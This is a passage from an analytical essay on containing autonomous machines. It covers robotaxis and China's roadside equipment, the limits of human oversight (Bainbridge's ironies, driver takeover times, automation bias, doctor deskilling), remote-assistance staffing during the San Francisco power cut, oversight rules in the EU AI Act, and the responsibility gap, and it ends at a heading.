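Floridi claimed in 2011 that driverless vehicles owed their progress more to surroundings better suited to them than to smarter machines. In 2019 he predicted that driverless cars would become a commodity "the day we can successfully envelop the environment around them". He thought an airport shuttle could plausibly drive itself, but not his village's school bus, which had to cope with snow, country roads and patchy satellite coverage.

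By September 2026, Waymo's driverless service was open to the public in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars drive on ordinary streets that nobody rebuilt for them, alongside pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

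Robotaxis seem to refute the idea that autonomous machines work because their surroundings have been changed to suit them. Lane markings, kerbs and traffic lights make streets easier for a driverless car, but they were there long before anyone could make such a car work, so they can't explain why robotaxis carry paying passengers in 2026 when they couldn't in 2011. The cars' sensors and software changed far more than the streets did. Waymo can also add territory faster than any city could rebuild its streets. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described an expansion the company planned to complete within a week.

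Waymo's trouble on freeways counts against Floridi's view in another way. Freeways are the closest thing in most American cities to Robbins's road because they exclude pedestrians and cyclists, yet Waymo had to leave them in November 2026. Keeping pedestrians and cyclists out had not made freeways predictable, because construction crews kept changing the lanes.

Floridi's defenders can reply that robotaxis do have an envelope. Waymo surveys an area in detail before it opens a service there, so each car starts with a map of the kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The company also decides where the service ends. When a situation is ambiguous, the car can request guidance from a remote worker. None of this is building work, but Floridi's own examples of enveloping included satellites and machine-readable documents.

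This reply is partly right. Remote workers are human partners who help the car with situations it can't handle, which makes them part of an envelope. A map leaves the street as it was but gives the car information in advance, much as a transmitter on a sign would. A service boundary only confines the car. So robotaxis are heavily contained, but this doesn't show that their surroundings have been adapted to them. The reply also risks making Floridi's claim impossible to refute, because if every map, boundary and helper counts as an envelope, any machine that works would have one.

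To help separate the two readings, a company could drive the same routes with and without its detailed map, with a safety driver on board, and compare how often the driver had to intervene. If the cars did nearly as well without the map, their own ability would explain most of their success, but if they did far worse, much of that success would depend on the map.

The amount of preparation each new city needs would also help show how much the cars depend on an envelope. Suppose Waymo's staff spent 100 hours preparing each square mile of its first city. If they still needed 90 hours per square mile in its fifteenth, each new area would depend on a new envelope, but if they needed only five, the cars would be handling unfamiliar streets mostly by themselves. A quick launch isn't enough to show that a city needed little preparation, since the surveying may have taken months beforehand. Comparing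 the number of calls to remote workers per thousand miles in old and new areas would provide a similar test.

On the evidence so far, Floridi was wrong if he meant that driverless cars would need rebuilt streets. The wider claim, that they depend on help from outside the vehicle, still holds, though outsiders can't measure to what extent. His example of the village bus is also still a fair challenge. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver in September 2026, and Denver gets plenty of snow, but driving there doesn't show that the cars could manage a country lane without a phone signal.

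### China's roadside equipment

China has the most ambitious current programme for making roads readable by cars. Under what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, cities put cameras, radar and radio units at junctions and connect them to cars through data centres. The government named 20 pilot cities in July 2024, and the pilots run until 2026.

Robotaxis already drive on unmodified roads, but a city may still pay for roadside equipment to help them drive better. *拆局：巨資建車路雲一體系統 重構城市運作* (2024), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao, cites a Chinese state magazine's report that passengers found robotaxis "a bit silly". The cars wouldn't change lanes to overtake, slowed too early at junctions and were generally slow. Experts blamed the limited view from a car's own sensors, which makes the software cautious. A camera on a pole can see past a lorry that blocks the car's view.

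People's Daily Online's *Chongqing's 'digital roads' serve as training grounds for smarter vehicles* describes how this works on a 50-kilometre network in Chongqing. When a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing, roadside sensors detected the movement and sent the data to the cloud, and the system commanded an approaching car to slow down and give way. Delay makes such commands less useful. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported one supplier's claim that its system combines sensor readings in about 50 milliseconds and makes joint decisions in about 100. If those delays add up, a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres before the command is ready. This delay is acceptable if the car could not detect the pedestrian itself, but a car that already detects her should brake without waiting for the command.

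The equipment is expensive. Beijing's 2024 tender offered 9.939 billion yuan for 6,050 junctions and a network centre, or about 1.6 million yuan per junction. Changchun, in north-east China, planned to spend 12.7 billion yuan ($1.75 billion) over three years, as Liu and Peng (2024) reported in *Changchun invests big in traffic infra*.

Reported totals for planned investment in the pilots differ by a factor of 20. Caixin Global's *'Vehicle-Road-Cloud' Integration Paves the Way for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gave a figure of more than 30 billion yuan, and ten weeks later Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2024) gave one of more than 600 billion. Neither fits well with the cities' own announcements. Beijing and Changchun alone account for 22.6 billion, which would leave very little of the lower total for the other 18 cities. But if all 20 spent as much as Changchun, they would need 254 billion, less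 than half the higher total. The two figures probably count different things, and both describe plans more than actual spending. Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* reported an industry estimate of 2.7 trillion yuan for the whole plan. That is about half a million yuan per kilometre for the more than 5.4 million kilometres of road China eventually wants to equip.

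The results so far are modest. In July 2026 an industry ministry official said that the pilot cities had installed more than 60,000 devices and served over 100,000 vehicles (Yang and Zhang, 2026, *Over 20,000 test licenses for intelligent connected vehicles issued in China*). Even using the lower national total, planned investment comes to about 300,000 yuan per vehicle served, more than the price of many new cars. That figure should fall, because the equipment will last for years and can serve more cars.

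Most cars can't use the roadside system yet. *China C-V2X* (2026), a report by the consultancy TechInsights, estimated that only about 4% of vehicles had the necessary radio equipment in 2025, across fewer than 30 production models. It forecast a rise to about 25% by 2030, but only with help from government mandates. By August 2026, about 2 million Chinese passenger cars had the equipment and about 61 million had Level 2 driver assistance, according to the technology site ITHome's *中国信通院：截至 8 月，国内约 1500 万辆乘用车具备领航驾驶辅助（NOA）功能* (2026). Drivers and carmakers have so far put much more of their money into the car itself than into connecting it to the roadside system. Huanqiu reported that the industry was still aiming to have at least one production model use data from that system by the end of 2026.

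Carmakers have good reasons not to rely on roadside equipment. A car has to drive safely in places without it, so using the equipment doesn't let the maker remove any sensors. The equipment also differed between cities. An executive at Mogo, which supplies these systems, told China Securities Journal (2024) that local projects lacked a common architecture and that roadside facilities were fragmented and often duplicated one another. A national standard for grading the equipment on city streets was still a draft in January 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), long after construction had started.

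In Beijing's demonstration zone, more than 1,500 vehicles have covered over 70 million kilometres in what Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) calls safe testing. This record doesn't show how much the equipped junctions help, because the robotaxis there also carry their own sensors, and Waymo has covered far greater distances without equipped junctions. A city could measure what the equipment adds by switching it off at randomly chosen junctions for a month, with the same cars running, and comparing hard braking, near misses and delays. This would be much cheaper than equipping another thousand junctions.

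### Upkeep, dependence and reversal

Altered surroundings work only while somebody maintains them, and funding for maintenance often ends while the machines are still in use. Taiwan's interior ministry spent over 100 million Taiwan dollars from 2019 to 2025 on detailed maps for 16 driverless-vehicle trials. UDN reported that the ministry stopped making and maintaining the maps at the end of 2025, and that a shared data platform had already closed that February. Auditors worried that companies would have to pay for maps of new areas themselves as Taipei was preparing its driverless buses. The ministry replied that it had completed its stage of the work, which may be true of a mapping standard, but maps need updating whenever somebody moves a lane.

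Physical equipment needs even more attention. In Beijing, a group of companies drafted a separate standard for operating and maintaining roadside devices. The explanatory notes in *车路云一体化路侧智能基础设施 第5部分*, from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, report equipment at 304 junctions across 60 square kilometres. They mention many kinds of device, including cameras, millimetre-wave radar and lidar. Each kind can get dirty, drift out of alignment or need new software.

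Small failure rates add up along a route. Suppose the equipment at each junction works 99% of the time, and that failures are independent. On a route with 20 junctions, all the equipment will work on 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of trips. On nearly one trip in five, the equipment will be out of order at one junction or more. A car that depends on the equipment will then have to stop, while one that uses it only as an extra source of information can carry on more cautiously.

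Dependence on altered surroundings tends to grow because it saves money. Volvo's robots are cheap because they have so little sensing of their own, but this also means that a failed camera or a lost Wi-Fi connection can affect every robot on that part of the route at once, whereas a sensor failure on a robot that carries its own sensors affects only that robot. Machines can also come to depend on surroundings that nobody altered for them. Dark traffic lights stranded many Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, though human drivers also struggled.

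A town can remove a reserved lane by repainting the road in a night, but platform doors are much harder to undo, because every train the operator buys afterwards needs doors in matching positions, and the new trains on Paris Line 1 have no driver's cab. An organisation that has made such an alteration has a strong reason to keep it, even if a better machine comes along that doesn't need it. Roadside equipment carries this risk because cars are improving quickly, and a city may still be paying for the equipment at its junctions when most cars no longer benefit from it.

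### Choosing between the machine and the place

Whether it is cheaper to alter the machines or the places they work in depends on how many there are of each. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020) suggests connecting hospital lifts to Wi-Fi, so that a simple robot can call one without pressing a button. Suppose connecting a lift costs £15,000 and giving a robot an arm to press the buttons costs £20,000. A hospital with three lifts and 12 robots would pay £45,000 to alter the lifts or £240,000 to alter the robots. A courier firm whose 12 robots visit 200 blocks of flats, each with one lift, would pay £3 million to alter the lifts, so it should buy the arms.

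Price isn't the only consideration. Someone making this choice can work through it in the following order:

1. Name the situation that the machine can't handle, and list every place where it could occur. "Busy streets" is too vague, but "a person stepping out from behind a parked bus at these six stops" is something an engineer can work on.
2. Check whether the machine ever leaves those places. If it does, it needs to handle the situation by itself, or at least stop safely, and altering the place can only be an addition.
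3. Compare the costs over the machine's whole life, including cleaning, repairs and software updates. Name the person who will pay for them in year five.
4. Find out who else has to adapt. Ramps and automatic doors help wheelchair users as well as robots, so they are easy to justify. A barrier that sends pedestrians on a long detour needs their agreement, and altering the machine may be fairer even if it costs more.
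5. Try a version that is easy to remove, such as paint, cones or a rented sensor, before building anything permanent. Loke warns that it may be hard to make an envelope that doesn't hinder the system inside it, and a trial is a cheap way to find out.
6. Switch the alteration off during the trial, without warning the machine's operators. If the machine doesn't stop safely or carry on safely, it isn't ready to depend on the alteration.

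## Putting human decisions around the machine's decisions

Restricting a machine and arranging its surroundings still leave some situations it can't handle. A robotaxi may come across a police officer signalling from behind a van, and a program that reads scans may be given a scan of a tumour unlike any in its training data. The usual answer is human oversight, in which a person approves what the machine does, monitors it or intervenes. This person can help only if she notices the situation, understands it and acts in time, which depends a great deal on her role.

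### What happens when the person does nothing

| Position | What the person must know | Time available | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | What the machine can do, and which ways of doing the task would be unacceptable | Usually hours or days | The machine doesn't start, or carries on with an old task |
| Approving each action | What the action will do, and enough about the case to form her own view | As long as the action can wait | The machine doesn't act, which is harmful if someone needs help |
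| Watching, with power to stop | What normal operation looks like, and how the machine fails | From the first visible sign until the harm, often seconds | The machine carries on |
| Answering its questions from afar | What surrounds the machine, and exactly what it is asking | Until waiting becomes dangerous, perhaps a minute in a traffic lane | The machine waits or falls back on a default |
| Reviewing afterwards | What the machine did, and what it should have done | Days or weeks | The same fault can happen again |

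A designer can make a system depend less on human attention by letting it proceed when nobody responds. If a payment needs a manager's approval, it waits while she is at lunch. Some software instead approves a request if nobody objects within ten minutes. This leaves the manager monitoring requests, with ten minutes to notice a problem, though the firm may still call it approval. A heavy workload can have a similar effect. An official who must approve 200 decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to check for a signature but not to read a benefits claim.

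In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's questions by giving advice or confirming something, but doesn't steer. The car keeps driving itself, so losing the video link needn't cause a crash. But the remote assistant knows only what the car's sensors and the screen show, and the answer can be wrong, as it was when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

Reviewing can't help anyone the machine has already harmed, but a reviewer can find patterns that a single case doesn't show. For example, someone with Waymo's fleet records could find six mistakes like the one a witness saw when a car passed a ramp closure sign in Phoenix.

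### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often leave people to watch the machine, although inattention is most dangerous in that role. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from aircraft, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this goes badly. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

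Studies of attention had found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, someone who watches it in eight-hour shifts will see a failure about once every 125 shifts, and has to be alert when it happens. An alarm can detect the failure, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways.

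Taking over is also hard, partly because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but after years of only watching, she may overshoot in both directions, as beginners tend to. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't get that time. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so she needs more skill than usual.

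An operator who checks a computer's decisions has little basis for overruling them if the firm installed the computer because it decides better than she does. She also can't follow its calculations as fast as it makes them, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. The machine should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. People can help when they have several minutes to work out what is happening. Operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand for a short time each shift or practising on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most reliable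 systems may need the most spending on training, because operators get so little practice in their daily work.

Her paper draws on earlier studies and industrial experience, and doesn't measure how often these problems cause accidents. A reassessment three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Later experiments on drivers and doctors test parts of her argument more directly.

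### How quickly drivers take over

In a Level 3 car, the driver may watch a film until the car signals her to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in driving simulators. The studies measured how long people took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event, such as a crashed vehicle blocking the lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it was slow partly because people used the time they had.

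Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning made a sound or vibrated. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something else. Age had no consistent effect.

A car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres in 2.72 seconds, well within the ten-second warning in UN Regulation 157, but these results are averages and don't show how long the slowest drivers take. If 95 drivers in 100 take 2.5 seconds and the other five take 12, the average is just under three seconds, yet a ten-second warning is too short for those five. Martens and Zhang (2020) made the same point about their own data in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, noting that collisions are outliers.

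These times also measure only how soon drivers act. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by more than about two degrees or pressed the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. A driver can do that without knowing whether there is a motorcycle beside her. Researchers often allow seven seconds, but one experiment found that drivers given that long had little awareness of the situation around them. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warnings ran from 5 to 15 seconds and left an average of about six seconds after the driver's first input.

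One proposal is for the car to predict how long the particular driver will need to take over, and to add a buffer. But a driver who sees no reason for a very early warning may take it for a false alarm. The idea is sensible, but the car would have to estimate the driver's readiness from cameras and pedal sensors, and methods for reading a driver's attention and state of mind are still immature.

The experiments support Bainbridge's view that people need much longer to understand what is happening than to act. They hardly test her claim about rare failures, since the participants knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen. A driver whose car has driven itself without trouble for two years has much less reason to stay ready. Even people paid to watch can stop paying attention, as the safety driver of an Uber test car did before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona,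 in 2018.

In most of these experiments, the car also alerted the driver to take over. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, associated alerts with takeover times about 65% shorter. But a car can give an alert only when it detects a problem. The Tesla that drove under a lorry at Williston gave its driver no warning, and in a case like that the driver has to notice the danger as well as take over.

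### Following wrong advice

A radiologist has more time than a driver but can still err by trusting the machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

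When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. If a clinic's software made mistakes on 200 of 10,000 scans, radiologists who did as well as the very experienced group would correct about 91 of those mistakes and miss the other 109.

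Those percentages don't apply directly to hospitals. The readers knew that no patient depended on their answers, there were few of them at each level, and a clinic would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 of every 40 images. The comparison between right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how well the same people would have graded the images without any suggestions. Still, the gap is so large that it would be reckless to assume that a qualified person will catch most of a machine's errors. Having radiologists record their own grade before they see the software's would probably help, but it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

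### Whether doctors lose their skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) carried out the most widely reported test in medicine of Bainbridge's claim about fading skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using software to point out polyps. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

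After the centres introduced the software, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without it in the three months before its introduction with examinations on the "off" days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

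It isn't clear that the software caused this worrying drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients after the change may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly reflect an unusually good quarter followed by an ordinary one.

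The figures for the "on" days give another reason for doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the doctors' own detection had declined and that the software made up part of the loss. But a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern by lowering the rate on both kinds of day.

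Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill built up over decades, especially as they kept doing colonoscopies without help on alternate days. The researchers suspect that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. If the researchers are right, more practice won't necessarily help, because the doctors still have the skill but have stopped looking as hard.

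*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but almost none of the increase from before to after remained once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. They found neither lasting improvement nor loss of skill.

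This result is more reassuring than the Polish one, but the two don't contradict each other. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from about 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under five millimetres, so doctors could have missed more small growths without affecting it. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. If software does make doctors less attentive, they may mostly miss small growths.

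The evidence from longer use is mildly encouraging. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without the software, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and those with low rates showed no significant change. That study wasn't randomised either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and treated that result as an early signal. At present, there is stronger evidence that people follow wrong advice than that routine use of AI erodes their skill.

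### How many people a fleet needs

Remote assistance avoids some of Bainbridge's problem, since the staff don't have to watch for rare failures. The car sends a request when it needs help. Regular requests keep the staff in practice, but remote assistance creates a staffing problem.

Suppose a firm runs 300 cars, and each sends its staff one question an hour that takes 30 seconds to answer on average. That makes 9,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 2.5 people busy. Three people would not be enough, because questions arrive in bunches. If questions arrive at random and the answers vary in length, a standard queueing formula shows that with three staff about 70% of questions have to wait, and the average wait over all questions is 42 seconds. With five staff, 13% wait and the average is under two seconds, though a cautious firm might employ ten.

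If something makes every car send twelve questions an hour, the fleet sends 3,600 an hour, which would take 30 people to answer. Ten staff can answer 1,200, so the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour.

That figure assumes that the cars keep driving and sending questions while they wait. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the queue grows more slowly and levels off with 200 of the 300 cars stopped in the road. The other 100 each send a question every five minutes, which makes 20 a minute, as many as the staff can answer. Each stopped car then waits about ten minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. The fleet gets most of the way to this state within ten minutes, probably before a manager could call in extra staff.

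The firm had four times as many people as it needed on an average day, but that was too few when a single event caused all the cars to send requests at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut hit San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that hundreds of police and fire crews directed traffic by hand.

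Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But that day the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It was carrying passengers again by Sunday evening.

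Waymo is candid about the cause but leaves out the numbers needed to judge its staffing, such as how many requests the cars sent, how many people were answering them and how long the longest wait was. The 7,000 signals show that many cars got through, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number that got stuck.

The regulators' first statements dealt more with the consequences of the stoppages than with their causes. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was working on rules requiring remote workers to meet high standards of safety and responsiveness. Faster responses from remote workers would have made a difference when stalled Waymo cars delayed an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes.

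Stopping to ask a human is a sensible default for one uncertain car, but it can block a city when hundreds of cars do it at once. The safety of a default therefore depends on how many machines are likely to fall back on it together. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This shortens the queue of requests by removing some human checks, which is reasonable if the workers nearly always confirmed what the car had proposed. Waymo must have records that would show whether they did, but it hasn't published them.

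A firm could also let one worker confirm, once for a whole district, that the lights are out and that every car there should treat them as four-way stops. This would have made the queue much shorter. But a wrong instruction would reach every car in the district, including those at junctions where the lights still work or a police officer is directing traffic. Each car would therefore still have to check the instruction against what its own sensors detect.

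### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Many laws and official policies require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 of them and argued that they make matters worse in two ways. First, the people they rely on mostly can't do the job, since they follow bad advice, override good advice and rarely notice the difference. Second, the policies give the algorithm a legitimacy it hasn't earned. An agency whose software gives poor risk scores can answer critics by saying that a trained official makes the final decision, without improving the scores. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official, who becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

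The reply to Green is that oversight works when the overseer has time, information and authority. Asatiani and colleagues studied Danish case workers who had all three when they checked documents for signatures. A judge who has twenty more hearings that day and gets a defendant's risk score from a system she can't inspect has authority but little time or information. On this view, the judge's case supports improving working conditions or using the software differently, but it doesn't show that oversight itself fails.

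This reply is right about the case workers, but accepting it means accepting much of what Green says. Time, information and authority cost money, and an agency that buys software to save staff time has a strong reason to spend less on them. The mammogram readers also had information, no patient waiting and full authority to disagree, and most of them still followed the wrong suggestions. So the three conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient. The overseer also has to be good at spotting the particular machine's errors, which only a test can establish.

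Green's proposal is close to this. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency says they will. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it. This seems better than simply requiring a human in the process, but it causes delay, which matters when the existing human decisions are also bad.

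Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than many of the policies Green criticised. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

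The Act therefore covers information and authority fairly well, but time much less so. Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per hour. An employer could satisfy the wording about training while giving a reviewer 18 seconds per decision, though a regulator might argue that oversight at that speed isn't effective. Telling people about automation bias is also a weak remedy, since someone can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. Most importantly, neither article expressly requires the organisation to measure how many of the machine's errors its overseers catch.

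Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from street cameras. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if both start from the software's claim that the faces match, they will tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, and the share they both miss could be much closer to 20%. The second check helps most when the person doing it has to pick the face from several candidates without knowing which one the software chose.

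None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cars come mainly under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

An organisation can use the extra time to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It could add 100 cases with known errors to a month's ordinary work, count how many the reviewers correct, and remove the cases before anyone acts on the results. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine if it is made to seem to fail more often than it does. The planted cases should therefore be a small share of the total, and the reviewers should know that some exist. If the reviewers correct 90 of the 100, the organisation has good evidence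 that its oversight works. If they correct 30, it should give them more time or a different task, and treat the machine as almost unsupervised until the figure improves.

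## Deciding who answers when a contained machine causes harm

Suppose an organisation learns that its reviewers correct only 30 of 100 planted errors, and leaves their workload unchanged. When one of the machine's real errors injures somebody, the reviewer who missed it is the easiest person to blame. But her manager knew she would probably miss it, and somebody else built the machine that made the error.

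Containment divides control of a machine among its maker, the operator who puts it to work, the supervisor who watches it, the people who maintain its surroundings and whoever set its limits. Suppose a delivery cart hits a visitor at a corner in a hospital. The maker designed the cart to slow down at markers on the floor, but a cleaner had laid a mat over the marker at this corner. The logistics manager had raised the cart's top speed to clear a backlog, relying on the markers to slow it down. That morning a supervisor had noticed the cart taking the corner fast, but assumed her display was faulty. The cart would have stopped in time if the marker had been uncovered or the top speed had not been raised. Each of these people can truthfully say that the accident would not have happened without somebody else's decision.

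Containment can also leave better evidence. If the hospital keeps old versions of the settings file containing the machine's speed limit, it can find out who raised the limit, when, and why.

People who ask who should answer for the accident may be asking about blame, legal liability, the duty to explain or the duty to prevent. A person deserves blame if they did wrong and could have known and done better. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or to accept a penalty, and the law often makes people pay even when they did nothing wrong. The duty to explain belongs to whoever can find out what happened and owes the injured person an account of it. The duty to prevent exists before any accident and covers checks, repairs and warnings. In the hospital, the cleaner probably deserves no blame, because nobody had told him what the marker was for. The hospital may have to pay anyway, the logistics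 manager has to explain the speed, and somebody should move the mat today to prevent another accident. A company can also hand a duty to someone else, as DJI did when it replaced its no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can bypass.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house through normal use of a candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

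Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect that it would. He thought programmers were gradually losing control of such machines. A system that learns by trial and error during use has to make mistakes to improve. He didn't think society would give up these machines, so he thought it would need a new way to deal with harm for which nobody was responsible.

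The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 but drew the opposite practical conclusion, that armies shouldn't use them. He thought killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths. He argued that programmers who disclosed a weapon's limitations aren't to blame for its choices, that a commander can't control those choices, and that nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.

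Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, considers the gap an illusion. His main example is a man who attaches a gun to a computer and points it at the street. Every minute the computer picks 0 or 1 at random and fires on a 1. When a passer-by dies, the man tells the police that he had no idea when the gun would go off. That is true, but it doesn't excuse him, because he chose to set the gun up there. Sætra thinks the same of anyone who releases a machine whose behaviour they can't predict. Excusing them would also give designers less reason to make their machines understandable, and some might claim that a machine was unpredictable when it wasn't.

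Sætra borrows from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century political philosopher, the distinction between performing an action and owning it. A representative acts, but the person who authorised him owns what he does. A machine can likewise act while its makers or users own its actions. Sætra considers how much risk the public should accept in return for innovation to be a political question. A legislature could even create limited-liability machines, as it created limited companies, if it thought the benefits were worth the extra risk-taking.

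The gun is a weaker example than it looks, because its owner knew it would probably kill someone eventually. The maker of the robot dog might have tested it around children for a year without an accident. It would be fair to make that company pay for the child's injuries, but not to call its engineers reckless. Sætra is therefore persuasive about liability, but Matthias still has a point about blame. Matthias chose to treat moral and legal responsibility together, and separating them removes much of his problem, because the injured child can be compensated even if nobody deserves blame, as happens after many ordinary accidents.

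Some people will still want to see somebody punished. The philosopher John Danaher called this unmet desire a retribution gap. Sætra replies that for Hobbes, punishment exists to correct behaviour, not to satisfy anger. He accepts, though, that anger can become dangerous if people lose faith in the law.

Sætra's argument also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the five or six people who contain a machine. Courts may find this difficult because, as Chinen (2016) explains in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility*, people are held liable much more readily for their own wrongdoing than for their association with other people or machines. The more a machine decides for itself, the harder it is to connect the harm to any one person's wrongdoing. Chinen therefore expects insurance and other ways of compensating victims to become more important.

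### Meaningful human control

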